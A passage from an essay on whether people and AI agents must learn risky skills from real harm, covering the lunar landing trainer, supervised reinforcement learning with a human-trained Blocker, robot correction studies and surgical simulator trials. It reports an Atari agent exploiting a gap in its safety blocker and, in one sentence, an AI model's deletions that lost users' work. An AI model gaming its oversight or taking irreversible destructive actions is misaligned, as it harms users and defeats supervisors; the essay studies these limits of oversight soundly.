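*Lunar Landing Training Vehicle NASA 952* (Jones, 2005) quotes Conrad's recollection that Gilruth asked how many flights NASA had been getting for each vehicle it lost. The answer was about 260, and finishing the training would take another 240 flights in the last trainer. If each flight carries a 1 in 260 chance of a crash, the chance of at least one crash in 240 flights is 1 − (259/260)²⁴⁰, or about 60%. Gilruth authorised the flights, though according to Conrad he nearly refused. The trainer survived them, and Eugene Cernan made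 the last one in November 1972, three weeks before leaving for the Moon.

All six Apollo landings succeeded, each with the commander at the controls. NASA's *The Lunar Landing Training Vehicle* says the landings would not have been possible without the skill the astronauts gained on these machines. The longer NASA history says it is impossible to know whether Armstrong would have landed safely without the training. I think the longer history is right, because every commander who landed had flown the trainer. The second astronaut in each lander had practised on the Langley mock-up instead, but none of them ever had to land the craft.

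The astronauts' testimony still has some value, because only they had used all three devices and then landed on the Moon. They had also run the trainer's risks themselves, so they had good reason to give it up if it wasn't useful. And Conrad didn't favour elaborate training machines in general. In the typed minutes he agrees that NASA no longer needed the moving simulators on which astronauts had practised docking.

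But the trainer was also a simulator in one sense, since it stood in for a lander that nobody could fly on Earth. It moved more realistically than the ground simulators, and it could kill the pilot. Armstrong and Conrad praised it mostly for its realistic movement, which a better ground simulator might have provided without the danger. Only some of Conrad's remarks, such as the one about having no reset, suggest that the danger itself was useful. NASA never had a machine that moved like the trainer but was safe to crash, so nobody could test the effects of the movement and the danger separately.

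The first Moon landing is also evidence against the strongest version of the view, that people can learn such a skill only by doing the real thing, because nobody had landed on the Moon before Armstrong did. The FAA cited the landings in support of simulator training, but it would have been fairer to add that the astronauts had flown something very like the lander, at some risk, and that NASA had first used such flights to correct errors in its ground simulators. Someone had to get that information from real flights, but not every later learner had to repeat them.

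### Which feedback a skill needs

Research on expertise describes more precisely when people learn from experience. In *Educating Intuition* (2001), the psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguishes "kind" from "wicked" learning environments. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and what people learn still applies when they use it. In a wicked one, feedback is missing or misleading. Hogarth gives the example of an early 20th-century doctor who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. Years of practice on real patients, with fatal consequences, convinced him that he was good at diagnosis, because the infections he caused seemed to confirm his predictions.

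Daniel Kahneman was known for studying errors in judgement, and Gary Klein for studying experts such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions very quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that we should trust an expert's intuition only if the situation contains regular cues to what will happen next and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Fire commanders and experienced nurses often meet both conditions. People who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts generally don't, however confident they feel.

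Neither condition requires harm. Hovering a lander meets both, because the craft responds to each movement of the controls within seconds. Learners need feedback on their own actions to acquire a skill like this, but a simulator can provide it if it responds as the real craft would. Live practice is valuable here mainly when it is the only accurate source of that feedback.

Surgeons can seldom learn to recognise a rare danger, such as the mistake that leads to a bile duct injury, from their own cases alone. They need feedback from real outcomes, which other surgeons' cases can provide.

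Knowing when to stop is even harder, because stopping hides what would have happened otherwise. A pilot who abandons an approach never finds out whether it would have ended in a crash, and one who continues and lands safely may conclude that the approach was fine. Learning from real consequences is therefore "wicked" here, meaning that the feedback is missing or misleading. A simulator is often better for learning this skill, because an instructor can run the same approach twice, abandoning it once and continuing it once.

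*Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) analyzes ten years of records on 71 heart surgeons who were taking up a new technique and together performed more than 6,500 operations with it. A failure meant that the patient died. Surgeons improved more after their own successes than after their own failures, but they learned more from colleagues' failures than from colleagues' successes. KC, Staats and Gino suggest that people tend to blame their own failures on bad luck and other people's failures on something those people did. Surgeons with more successes behind them, or more exposure to colleagues' failures, were better at learning from their own failures.

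Surgeons' successes and failures weren't randomly assigned, so differences between surgeons or their patients may explain some of this pattern. Still, it counts against the view that trainees have to make their own serious mistakes. Surgeons seem to have learned relatively little from the mistakes that most harmed their own patients, while their colleagues could learn from those mistakes without harming anyone else. Surgeons may still need live operations, because they learned a good deal from their own successes.

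People do seem able to learn from their own failures when the consequences are minor. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compares college students with AI agents in games whose rules they had to discover by playing. After a worse round, the students reached a new personal best in the next round 33% of the time, against 22% for the agents. The students also varied their actions more, while the agents tended to repeat a strategy that worked reasonably well. The only consequence of a bad round was a low score, which may have made it easier to try something else. The study didn't test versions of the games with serious consequences for failure, so its results don't show how much the low stakes mattered.

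### Real outcomes that harm nobody

Real outcomes don't have to be harmful, as forecasting shows. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests in which people and AI systems give probabilities for future events, and scores them once the outcomes are known. The forecasters don't influence those outcomes. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

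This shows that real events can measure competence without anyone being hurt, but it doesn't show that the AI systems became competent by learning from those events. A typical system in these contests gives a question and some recent news to an existing language model. The model doesn't change when its score comes in. Much of the improvement probably came from better language models, which learned from text, and from developers who adjusted their systems between contests.

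An AI system can learn directly from real outcomes, though. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel et al., 2025) trained a fairly small language model on questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events, and rewarded it according to how the events had turned out. Its forecasts became about as accurate as those of much larger models. These were grounded rewards of the kind Silver and Sutton want, and the model's thousands of bad guesses during training affected nobody.

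Forecasting is an unusually favourable case because the forecaster only watches. A surgeon needs to know what a cut will do, and an astronaut learning to hover needs to feel what a push on the controls does. Records of other people's actions can help, but eventually the learner has to act and will sometimes get it wrong. NASA prepared for such mistakes by grounding its vehicle for several months while engineers updated the ejection seat, which later saved all three pilots who lost control.

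## The case for live practice under a supervisor who can step in

The ejection seats saved three pilots but none of the vehicles. A supervisor with a second set of controls can sometimes save both by taking over before the learner's mistake does any damage. People who favour supervised practice agree with Silver and Sutton that a learner needs real feedback on its own actions, but they think it can get that feedback without anyone being hurt.

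In supervised live practice, the learner acts on something real while someone more competent watches and can replace a bad action with a safer one. Hospitals, airlines and robotics laboratories all use some version of this. A senior surgeon watches a trainee remove a gallbladder and takes the instruments if the trainee starts to work on the wrong duct. A training captain sits beside a pilot who is new to an airliner and can take the controls at any moment. An engineer watches a robot arm learning to plug in a cable and steers it by hand when it is about to bend the connector.

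Supervised live practice prevents harm only if the learner's errors become visible while there is still time to act and can still be reversed at that point. The supervisor must also be more competent than the learner, mainly at noticing trouble and getting out of it.

These conditions can be hard to meet in gallbladder surgery. A trainee who has started to clear tissue from around the wrong duct can stop, but nobody can undo a cut to the duct, so the senior surgeon has to notice the mistake before the trainee cuts. Both surgeons are looking at the same screen, and the supervisor may misread the image just as the trainee did. Even when all three conditions hold, the supervisor has to act in time, which the instructor on the fatal training flight at New Orleans did not do.

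### Blocking catastrophes in video games

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues asked whether a reinforcement learning agent could learn a task without causing any catastrophes if a person checked every move. They defined a catastrophe as any action the supervisor considered unacceptable even at the start of training. For example, a self-driving car may drive too slowly while it learns, but it may never hit a pedestrian.

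At first, the person checks each action the agent proposes against the state of the game and either lets it through or substitutes a safe one. When the person blocks an action, the agent also receives a penalty instead of the usual reward. The computer saves every proposal with a label showing whether the person blocked it. The researchers then train a classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. Once the Blocker does well on examples it has not seen, it permanently replaces the person. The researchers set it to block too much rather than too little, since missing a catastrophe is worse than stopping a harmless move.

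The researchers tested this on three Atari games, with two of them as supervisors. They chose one outcome in each game to treat as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. The supervisors watched for about four and a half hours with the game slowed down, and the Blocker then ran for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Agents with no supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The supervised agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, and they still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker even stopped an agent that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

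Road Runner went less well. The player scores by eating birdseed while a coyote gives chase, and agents often learn that dying at the right moment lets them repeat the first level, where points are easier to get. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent began to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker apparently failed to classify that unfamiliar position as dangerous, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels on their 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. This cut the average death rate to a twentieth of its earlier level, or 0.1 deaths per 1,000 frames, compared with 5 without supervision.

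The agent tried different actions and repeated those that scored well, including ones that exploited a gap in the Blocker. It was not trying to deceive anyone. A trainee surgeon is much easier to supervise, because the trainee also wants the patient to survive.

Saunders and colleagues also estimated the human time the method needs, C, as t × ρ × N, where t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, N is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker has to learn from, and ρ is the number of observations the person must watch per attempt. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. The total was this low because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes often. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that careful, someone would have had to watch it for 110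 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with ledges to fall off in many different rooms, they estimated a year or more.

The safer a learner is, the longer a person has to watch it to collect enough examples of danger. This is a problem for anyone supervising a capable agent whose errors are rare but serious.

The games were also easier to supervise than many real tasks. The researchers chose only catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment, so the supervisors needed no skill at the games. Losing a point in Pong would have been harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames before the ball goes past.

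### Robots that learn with human corrections

In work with real robots, the supervisor usually teaches the robot as well as preventing harm. The supervisor takes control, corrects the robot's mistake and hands control back, and the robot learns from the correction as well as from its own attempts.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms to do jobs such as pushing a memory card into a motherboard, fitting a panel to a car dashboard and threading a timing belt over pulleys. For most tasks, training began with 20 to 30 human demonstrations. An operator then watched the robot practise and took over with a 3D mouse when it got stuck or was heading for a position it could not escape. As a further safeguard, the software driving the arms limited what they could do on contact.

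Training took one to two and a half hours for most tasks, and six hours for the timing belt. The operator stepped in often at first, then less often and more briefly, until the robots needed no corrections. In the final tests, the robots succeeded on all 100 attempts at each task, and on all ten attempts at assembling a whole IKEA shelf. Robots that learned by imitation succeeded on an average of 49.7% of attempts, with a comparable amount of human help on most tasks.

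The corrections mattered a great deal for some tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the robot's success rate was 48% on the memory card and 0% on the dashboard, though it still reached 100% at flipping an object in a pan. The researchers considered live correction unsuitable for flipping and for one other task, whipping a single block out of a Jenga tower, which is presumably over too fast for anyone to intervene. The robot learned the Jenga task from 30 demonstrations and its own attempts, which was acceptable because a fallen tower hurts nobody.

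Newer systems start from a vision-language-action model, a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The robotics company Physical Intelligence describes its method as demonstrating a task to the robot, coaching it with corrections and then letting it improve through practice. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used this method to teach a robot to assemble cardboard boxes. They ran two rounds of practice, each with 600 trials in which the robot worked alone and 360 in which an expert intervened. Afterwards, the robot folded and labelled about 90% of boxes within the ten-minute limit. It also reached a success rate above 90% at folding T-shirts and shorts, with no corrections during practice.

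Amin and colleagues think corrections are good for fixing large mistakes and for showing a robot things it would not have tried. They do not expect corrections to improve finer points such as speed, because taking over disrupts the work and even experts do it inconsistently.

In 2026 several groups got good results from a few hours of practice. In *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), robots practised only the hardest few seconds of each task. With 15 minutes to five hours of robot data per task, their success at driving in a small screw rose from 20% to 65%. In half its attempts at plugging in an Ethernet cable, the trained robot was faster than any human demonstration, so a supervisor can be useful without being better at the task. The 2024 method of Luo and colleagues failed to learn the Ethernet task from the same amount of data, which suggests that its perfect scores depended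 partly on the choice of tasks.

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 16 robots practise eight tasks at once, including restocking shelves and brewing tea, while people intervened when necessary. After four hours, or about 60 hours of robot time, the robots' shared model averaged a score of 95% across the eight tasks. On the four longest tasks, where the scoring gives partial credit, it averaged 91%, compared with 68% for a model that had learned only from demonstrations.

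Researchers are also trying to reduce the amount of supervision needed. *BEE* (2026) describes unrestricted exploration as far too costly on real robots, and trains a model to predict how a person would correct each movement. Its robots averaged 91.2% across three real tasks and one simulated task, against 57.5% and 42.1% for two rival methods. They also needed the least intervention on the real tasks. *UniIntervene++* (2026) goes further by training a second program to decide when to take over, what to do and when to hand back control, with a person as a last resort.

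In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), experts demonstrate the task and correct the robots at first, then stop. The robots keep learning by imitating the parts of one another's successful attempts that most resemble the moments before a failure. With 96 robots learning together, success at packing phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. People no longer corrected the robots' movements, but they still had to reset the scene and mark each attempt as a success or a failure.

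Robots, too, still get help when they do paid work. In February 2026 Physical Intelligence reported that one of its models had packed customers' orders for a full shift at "96.4% autonomy", which presumably means people stepped in for the rest.

These experiments show that robots can learn delicate work quickly on real equipment. They are weaker evidence about preventing harm, since most of the possible mistakes would only result in a dropped part or spilled coffee, and a success rate does not distinguish a harmless failure from an expensive one. The computer that Luo and colleagues' robots assembled did start up, which is one direct sign that the robots were gentle.

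### How much harm gets past the supervisor

Suppose a learner makes e serious errors per 1,000 actions and the supervisor catches a share c of them. Over N actions, the expected number of uncaught errors is N × (e / 1,000) × (1 − c).

In Road Runner, if we count each frame as an action, the unsupervised agent made 5 fatal errors per 1,000 actions and the supervised agent made 0.1, about what we would expect from a supervisor who catches 98% of them. Such a supervisor will probably let no fatal errors through over 1,000 actions, but the chance that at least one gets through rises to about 63% over 10,000 actions.

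The long-run outcome depends on whether the learner improves. The last column of the table assumes that the learner's error rate halves after every 10,000 actions.

| Actions | Uncaught errors if the learner never improves | Uncaught errors if its error rate keeps halving |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 2 |

The improving learner makes only about 100 errors however long it continues, and the supervisor misses two of them. Supervised practice is attractive because the harm is mostly confined to the learning period and the supervisor prevents most of it. Teachers can reduce the harm further by starting live practice later. In *EXPO-FT* (2026), for example, people demonstrate a task until the robot succeeds at least 40% of the time, and only then let it learn by trial and error, with an operator ready to correct it.

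But real learners usually settle at some error rate above zero, and a supervisor with little to do may stop paying attention. If the rate levels off at 1 error per 100,000 actions and the supervisor now catches only half, the supervisor will miss about five errors over the next million actions, more than during the whole learning period. That may be acceptable if the errors are dropped boxes, but not if even one would be a catastrophe. To keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1% over a million actions at the original error rate, the supervisor could miss at most one error in 500,000.

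A trainee surgeon performs hundreds of supervised operations, so even an imperfect supervisor can do a lot of good. The same supervisor would be much less useful to a software agent that issues millions of commands.

### Tired supervisors and fast agents

The most obvious objection is that people are bad at watching for rare events. The Road Runner experiment offers some support, since researchers supervising their own experiment for a few hours still left enough wrong labels to matter. One response is to automate the watching, as the Blocker and *UniIntervene++* do. Saunders and colleagues also suggest calling a person only when the agent nears something dangerous or unfamiliar, but they point out that the program deciding when to call must never overlook a new kind of catastrophe. Theorists have proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent can avoid catastrophe while asking for help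 less and less often.

An agent may also act too fast for anyone to stop it. The Pong supervisors needed 0.8 seconds to judge each observation, and in that time a robot that updates its movements 50 times a second has made 40 more updates. Robot operators can still step in because an arm does not travel far in 0.8 seconds. They can also see that a plug is badly aimed before it touches the socket, but a command to delete a file gives no such warning.

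Software has an advantage here, though, because a system can hold any irreversible command until a person approves it and let the rest through. In the episode with the virtual machines, GPT-5.6 Sol would not have lost anyone's work if its deletions had needed approval and the user had read the names. But waiting for approval takes time, and Saunders and colleagues warn that slowing a computer task to human speed may make learning impractically slow. Somebody also has to know in advance which commands are irreversible.

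Sometimes the supervisor is not competent enough. *ROVE* (2026) deals with humanoid robots, whose bodies and many-jointed hands are so hard to control remotely that people's corrections are often hesitant, inefficient or wrong. A robot that copied every correction would learn the mistakes too, so *ROVE* has it estimate which parts of a correction helped. This can help the robot learn from poor corrections afterwards, but it does not help the operator prevent an accident in the moment.

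### Learning to recover

Protected learners may never see what happens when a mistake goes uncorrected, and so may not learn to recover from one. The FAA made a similar complaint about instructors in real aircraft when it argued for simulators.

The Pong agent did not become safe to leave alone. After mastering the game, it still attempted a forbidden move about once every 100 episodes, and the Blocker had to keep stopping it. Protection may not have been to blame, because Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe once the supervisor had stopped blocking them, and those agents never entirely stopped causing catastrophes. The problem in Pong seems to have been forgetting. As an agent went on learning, the probability it gave to a forbidden move drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts stopped only when the researchers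 switched off learning and made the agent always choose its most probable action.

Supporters of supervision can also reply that corrections teach recovery, because a correction, unlike a smooth demonstration, starts from the learner's latest mistake and shows how to fix it. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which trains humanoid robots for shop work, therefore treats every human correction as an example to follow, even if the system scores the action poorly.

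To test recovery, Luo and colleagues forced a robot's gripper open in the middle of a task, or moved a motherboard while the robot was inserting a card into it. The robot picked the part up again or followed the moving slot, which they attribute to its own exploration. In their experience, robots improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise left them alone. Long interventions that ended in success were harmful early in training, because they led the robot to overestimate how likely it was to succeed.

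This suggests that a supervisor should let an error develop far enough for the learner to see where it leads. The supervisor can wait a while when a robot is mishandling a cable, but hardly at all when a surgical trainee is about to cut the wrong duct.

### Testing the learner alone

While a supervisor is correcting the learner, a good success rate may reflect the supervisor's competence as much as the learner's. To find out whether the learner can act safely alone, we would need to count the serious errors it attempts per 1,000 actions without help, including after someone has deliberately put it in difficulty. These attempts can be counted without causing harm. Saunders and colleagues left the Blocker on and recorded what it stopped, and a good simulator could serve the same purpose after live training.

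Such a test has to be long. If a learner makes no serious errors in n independent attempts, we can be 95% confident only that its rate of serious errors is below about 3/n. A perfect score on 100 attempts is therefore consistent with an error rate of about 3%, and it would take about 30,000 attempts without a serious error to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

To find out whether a supervisor's protection leaves gaps in learners' skills, researchers could randomly assign learners to supervisors who step in early or late, then test both groups alone on unfamiliar faults. For surgeons and pilots, the closest measure in everyday practice is how often the supervisor takes over, which some surgical trials record. But takeovers can become rarer because the learner has improved or because the supervisor trusts them more, so someone who doesn't know the learner should also review recordings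 of the cases.

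## Do surgeons trained on simulators match those trained on patients?

Seymour and colleagues predicted in 2002 that simulators would "train out" the learning curve. In their trial of gallbladder removal, supervising surgeons took over six times, always from residents (doctors training in a specialty) who had not practised on the simulator.

All 16 residents in the trial had their usual training, and a randomly chosen half also practised on a virtual reality simulator. Each resident then operated with a surgeon who did not know which group the resident was in. Two surgeons later watched recordings of the operations, without knowing who was operating, and noted for each minute whether any of eight kinds of error had occurred. The simulator group averaged 1.19 errors per operation and the control group 7.38.

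According to the paper's abstract, the simulator group also worked 29% faster. But in the body of the paper, Seymour and colleagues report that this difference was not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it. A later review, *Transferability of Simulation-Based Training in Laparoscopic Surgeries* (Spiliotis, Spiliotis and Palios, 2020), repeats the 29% without that qualification. Time matters because the assessors scored errors for each minute of surgery, so a slower surgeon had more chances to be marked down. But even if the control group did take 1.4 times as long, it still made more than four times as many errors per minute as the simulator group.

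The assessors scored only the stage when the resident separates the gallbladder from the liver. By then the surgeons had identified and cut the ducts. The trial therefore couldn't show whether simulator practice prevents surgeons from misidentifying a duct, the mistake behind most bile duct injuries.

### Practice on top of live training

A larger add-on trial, *Simulation-based mastery learning improves patient outcomes in laparoscopic inguinal hernia repair* (2011), tracked patient outcomes. Zendejas, Cook and colleagues had 50 residents each do a keyhole repair of a groin hernia, then randomly assigned 26 of them to an online course and a hernia simulator. These residents practised until they could do the simulated repair as well as experts, which took 7 to 27 attempts. In all, the 50 residents did 219 repairs on 146 patients.

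The simulator group was faster, averaging 34 minutes to the control group's 48, and scored higher for skill. MDedge's *Simulator Tops Standard Training for Laparoscopic Hernia Repair*, a medical news report from the conference where Zendejas presented the trial, gives the complication rates. Complications during surgery, such as a tear in the lining of the abdomen, occurred in 7% of the simulator group's operations and 29% of the control group's. Later complications, such as difficulty urinating, followed 9% and 26% of operations, and patients had to stay overnight after 7% and 21%.

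Zendejas and colleagues also give odds ratios, which compare the odds of an event in two groups, adjusted for differences in patients, residents and supervisors. These are much more extreme than the plain percentages, at 0.14 for complications during surgery, 0.04 for later complications and 0 for overnight stays. An odds ratio of 0 would normally mean that none of the simulator group's patients stayed overnight, but 7% did, according to MDedge's figures. The statistical model probably gave unreliable estimates because there were few events, so the percentages are a better guide to the size of the benefit.

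Each resident in the simulator group also had a personal instructor during practice. The trial shows that a simulator and an instructor together improve on ordinary training, but not how much of the improvement came from the simulator.

Not every add-on trial has found a benefit. The review by Spiliotis and colleagues covers 18 randomised trials of keyhole surgery that tested trainees in real operations. The simulator group did not do worse in any of them. But in one, by Nilsson and colleagues, 36 novices learned to hold the camera for another surgeon, and those who had practised on a simulator did better than the rest in a simulated test, but not in the operating theatre.

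Naples, French and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Simulation Training on Operative Performance in General Surgery*, had nine first-year residents sew two ends of bowel together in a real operation before a three-hour simulator session and in another after it. Surgeons who did not know which operation came first gave them a median score of 3 both times, but the residents' median confidence in their own skill rose from 1 to 4 out of 5. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest improvement in skill. Still, if confidence grows faster than skill, a short course could make a novice less likely to stop and call for help.

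More simulator practice may give better results. *Simulation-trained junior residents perform better than general surgeons on advanced laparoscopic cases* (2017) describes a 16-session course, after which ten junior residents used staples to join two parts of the bowel in real patients. Experts did not need to take over from any of them, but did take over from six of the 12 qualified general surgeons who did the same operation without taking the course. The result is impressive, but participants were not randomly assigned, and the general surgeons may have had little experience of this procedure.

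### Fewer complications, but hardly fewer cases

An international trial called SIMULATE tested whether simulator practice makes surgeons' early ureteroscopies safer and shortens the learning curve. In ureteroscopy, a surgeon passes a thin telescope through the bladder and up towards the kidney, usually to remove a stone.

The trial recruited 94 residents who had each done no more than ten of these procedures. The extra training was a two- to three-day course on virtual reality simulators, physical models and, where available, cadavers, according to the trial's entry in a public register, ISRCTN's *Simulation in urological training and education* (2016). Both groups then learned in the operating theatre as usual, and the researchers followed each resident for 25 procedures or 18 months.

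Aydın, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Simulation-based Training on Surgical Proficiency and Patient Outcomes*, report on the 65 residents who sent in results, covering 1,140 procedures. They counted a resident as proficient after three operations in a row with a score of at least 28 on a standard scale of surgical skill. In the simulator group, 21 residents became proficient, after a median of eight procedures, compared with 18 in the other group, after a median of nine.

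At any given stage, a simulator-trained resident who was not yet proficient was about 1.4 times as likely as one in the other group to become proficient at the next operation (hazard ratio 1.41, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 2.75). Given that range, the course might have slowed residents down by about a quarter or made them learn nearly three times as fast. However, the simulator group's patients had 15 complications, compared with 37 in the other group.

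The two results are compatible because residents can need the same number of cases to become proficient but have different risks of complications along the way. Suppose two residents both become proficient at their ninth operation. One starts with a 12% risk of a complication and the other with a 6% risk, and both risks fall steadily to 3%. Over the nine operations, we would expect 0.68 complications from the first resident and 0.41 from the second, or 40% fewer.

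The medians also exclude residents who never became proficient during the trial. There were 11 in the simulator group and, going by the group sizes in Healthcare in Europe's *Simulation training helps hone advanced surgical skills*, 15 in the other. The complication totals still include their patients, so a course that made the weakest residents safer could reduce complications without changing the median.

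The skill score may also have been too crude to detect a real difference in learning. Supervisors scored their own residents, and although they were not supposed to know who had taken the course, such scores can be unreliable. *The SIMULATE ureteroscopy training curriculum* (Aydın, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) compared scores given on the spot during the course with scores that two experts gave from video. The experts' scores were moderately correlated with each other but agreed poorly with those given on the spot. The researchers had planned to use a second scale, specific to ureteroscopy, which might have picked up the errors that led to complications, but they removed it from the main outcome in October 2019, the month the trial ended.

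Chance is another possible explanation. If the two groups did about the same number of operations and complications are independent, a split of complications at least as uneven as 15 to 37 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Complications may not be independent, since one careless resident can cause several. The evidence on injuries to the ureter, the tube between the kidney and the bladder, is weaker. There were three in the simulator group and nine in the other. Aydın and colleagues give a p-value below 0.001, which is hard to reconcile with such small numbers, because under the same assumptions a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 15% of the time.

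Aydın and colleagues also conclude that simulator-trained residents needed fewer procedures to master flexible ureteroscopy, the harder version. But the hazard ratio was 0.89, with an interval from 0.39 to 2.02, so either group could have been faster.

I trust the overall drop in complications more than the other results, especially since the hernia trial's result was in the same direction. But both trials added simulator training to the usual training, so neither shows that the simulator could have replaced any operations.

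### Practice instead of live training

Replacement trials are much rarer. Spiliotis and colleagues include one, by Franzeck and colleagues, in which 24 medical students learned to hold the camera either on a simulator or in the operating theatre. Both groups improved, and they did not differ significantly when tested in the theatre. Most of the other evidence comes from endoscopy, in which a doctor examines the gut with a camera on a flexible tube.

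In *A Prospective Randomized Trial Comparing a Virtual Reality Simulator to Bedside Teaching* (2003), Gerson and Van Dam had nine residents learn to examine the lower part of the colon using only a simulator, while seven learned on patients. All sixteen then examined real patients. The simulator group reached the splenic flexure, a bend in the colon near the spleen, without help in 10 of 34 examinations (29%), compared with 23 of 32 (72%) for the group that had learned on patients. Patients' discomfort did not differ significantly between the groups.

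The two groups differed in how they were taught as well as in what they practised on. According to *Validation of a Tool-Based Visual Anorectal Examination Advanced Simulator*, which summarises earlier trials, the simulator group had two weeks' access to a machine with six sample cases and feedback on their performance. The other group examined ten patients while a consultant watched and commented. The simulator group might have done better with a good teacher.

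In a fairer comparison, *Training and transfer of colonoscopy skills* (Haycock, Koch and colleagues, 2010), 36 beginners received 16 hours of training in colonoscopy, an examination of the whole colon, either on a simulator or on patients. Experts who didn't know how each beginner had trained then assessed each one on three live cases. The simulator group did much better on simulated cases, but the groups did not differ significantly on live cases.

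A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one, so the result doesn't establish that 16 hours on the simulator are as good as 16 hours on patients. If each group of 18 did 54 live cases and completed half of them, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion rates would extend about 19 percentage points in each direction. A trial of this size might well have missed a reduction in the true completion rate from 50% with patient training to 35% with simulator training. The real uncertainty is even greater, because three cases by the same trainee provide less information than three cases by different trainees.

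To show equivalence, researchers must decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then collect enough data to rule it out. They also need a test that separates good trainees from bad ones. Haycock and colleagues warn that their assessment tools may not have been sensitive enough to distinguish between beginners. After 16 hours of training, nearly everyone is still poor at colonoscopy, so two groups can look alike even if one has learned more.

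*Virtual reality simulation training for health professions trainees in gastrointestinal endoscopy* (2025), a Cochrane review by Sabrie, Khan and colleagues, combined two trials, with 174 procedures in total, that compared training on a simulator with training on patients. Trainees who had learned on a simulator completed procedures independently less than half as often as those who had learned on patients (ratio 0.45, confidence interval 0.27 to 0.74). The reviewers rated the certainty of this result as low and concluded that there was not enough evidence to advise for or against replacing early training on patients with simulation.

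The two trials are probably the ones just described, since Gerson and Van Dam's 66 examinations and Haycock's 108 add up to 174. If so, the result depends mostly on the older trial, which alone gives a ratio of 0.41 and would carry about four-fifths of the weight in a simple pooled estimate. The figure of 0.45 would then largely reflect how 16 residents performed in 2003, when one group learned from a consultant and the other from a simulator. The 2018 version of the same review gives identical figures, so the reviewers had found no new data on this outcome by their last search, in October 2023.

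The same review has better evidence comparing simulator training with no training. In six trials with 815 procedures, simulator-trained beginners completed procedures independently 1.62 times as often as untrained ones, so beginners do learn something on the simulator that helps with real patients. But neither replacement trial followed trainees beyond their first few live cases, so neither could show whether a simulator can make someone competent.

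### Where the advantage ends

The evidence on competence comes from add-on trials, some of which followed trainees for much longer. *Multicenter, randomized, controlled trial of virtual-reality simulator training in acquisition of competency* (Cohen, Cohen and colleagues, 2006) studied 45 doctors in their first year of specialist training at 16 hospitals. A randomly chosen group practised colonoscopy on a simulator for ten hours, without a teacher, before their first patient. Supervisors then graded each doctor's first 200 real colonoscopies.

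The simulator group did better at first, mostly over the first 80 cases. But the median doctor in each group needed 160 cases to reach 90% competence. The transfer effectiveness ratio used in flight training, with cases in place of flight hours, is therefore (160 − 160) / 10 = 0.

That ratio doesn't count the better examinations that the first 80 patients received, which are a good reason to use the simulator even if it doesn't shorten training. But this benefit is much smaller than the one Seymour and colleagues had in mind. The simulator gave doctors more skill at the start, but they still had to learn the rest on patients.

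The advantage can disappear sooner. In another trial that Spiliotis and colleagues review, Palter and colleagues gave 10 of 20 residents a course that included simulator practice, then assessed five gallbladder removals by each resident. Those who took the course did better in the first four operations, but there was no significant difference in the fifth.

Trainees might improve further with more than ten hours of practice. *Simulated colonoscopy training leads to improved performance during patient-based assessment* (Koch, Ekkelenkamp et al., 2015) followed 18 beginners who did either 50 or 100 simulated colonoscopies and were tested on real patients along the way. The average distance they could insert the tube into a patient rose from 29 to 64 cm, but the simulator stopped helping after about 60 runs. All the trainees used the simulator, so the study can't rule out that some of the improvement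 came from the tests on patients, though that would not explain why the improvement stopped.

An earlier experiment suggests one reason for the limit. *Teaching Colonoscopy* (2014), Koch's doctoral thesis, describes 30 beginners who practised on a simulator in four sessions within five days. Their median time to reach the far end of the simulated colon fell from 23 minutes at first to 6.4 minutes by the fourth session, not far behind the 4 minutes taken by experts who had each done more than 1,000 real colonoscopies. The simulator also estimated the share of time the virtual patient spent in excessive pain, and the median was 0% for the beginners and 1% for the experts.

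No one would let those beginners treat patients after four sessions. They had seen the same simulated colon in every session, while the experts were seeing it for the first time, so the comparison overstates the beginners' skill. But it shows how quickly a trainee can approach a simulator's maximum score, after which they learn little from more practice. Koch warns that people may learn tricks that work only on the machine. A review in the same thesis of four studies that used simulators to assess competence concludes that performance on the simulator did not reflect competence with patients.

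A better simulator, with many different colons and harder problems, might raise the limit. The machines in these trials are old, so we can't tell from the results how far a trainee could get with the best ones available in 2026. But the results suggest that a hospital should check whether trainees' performance on patients is still improving before it prescribes another 50 hours of simulated practice.

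### How much patients benefit

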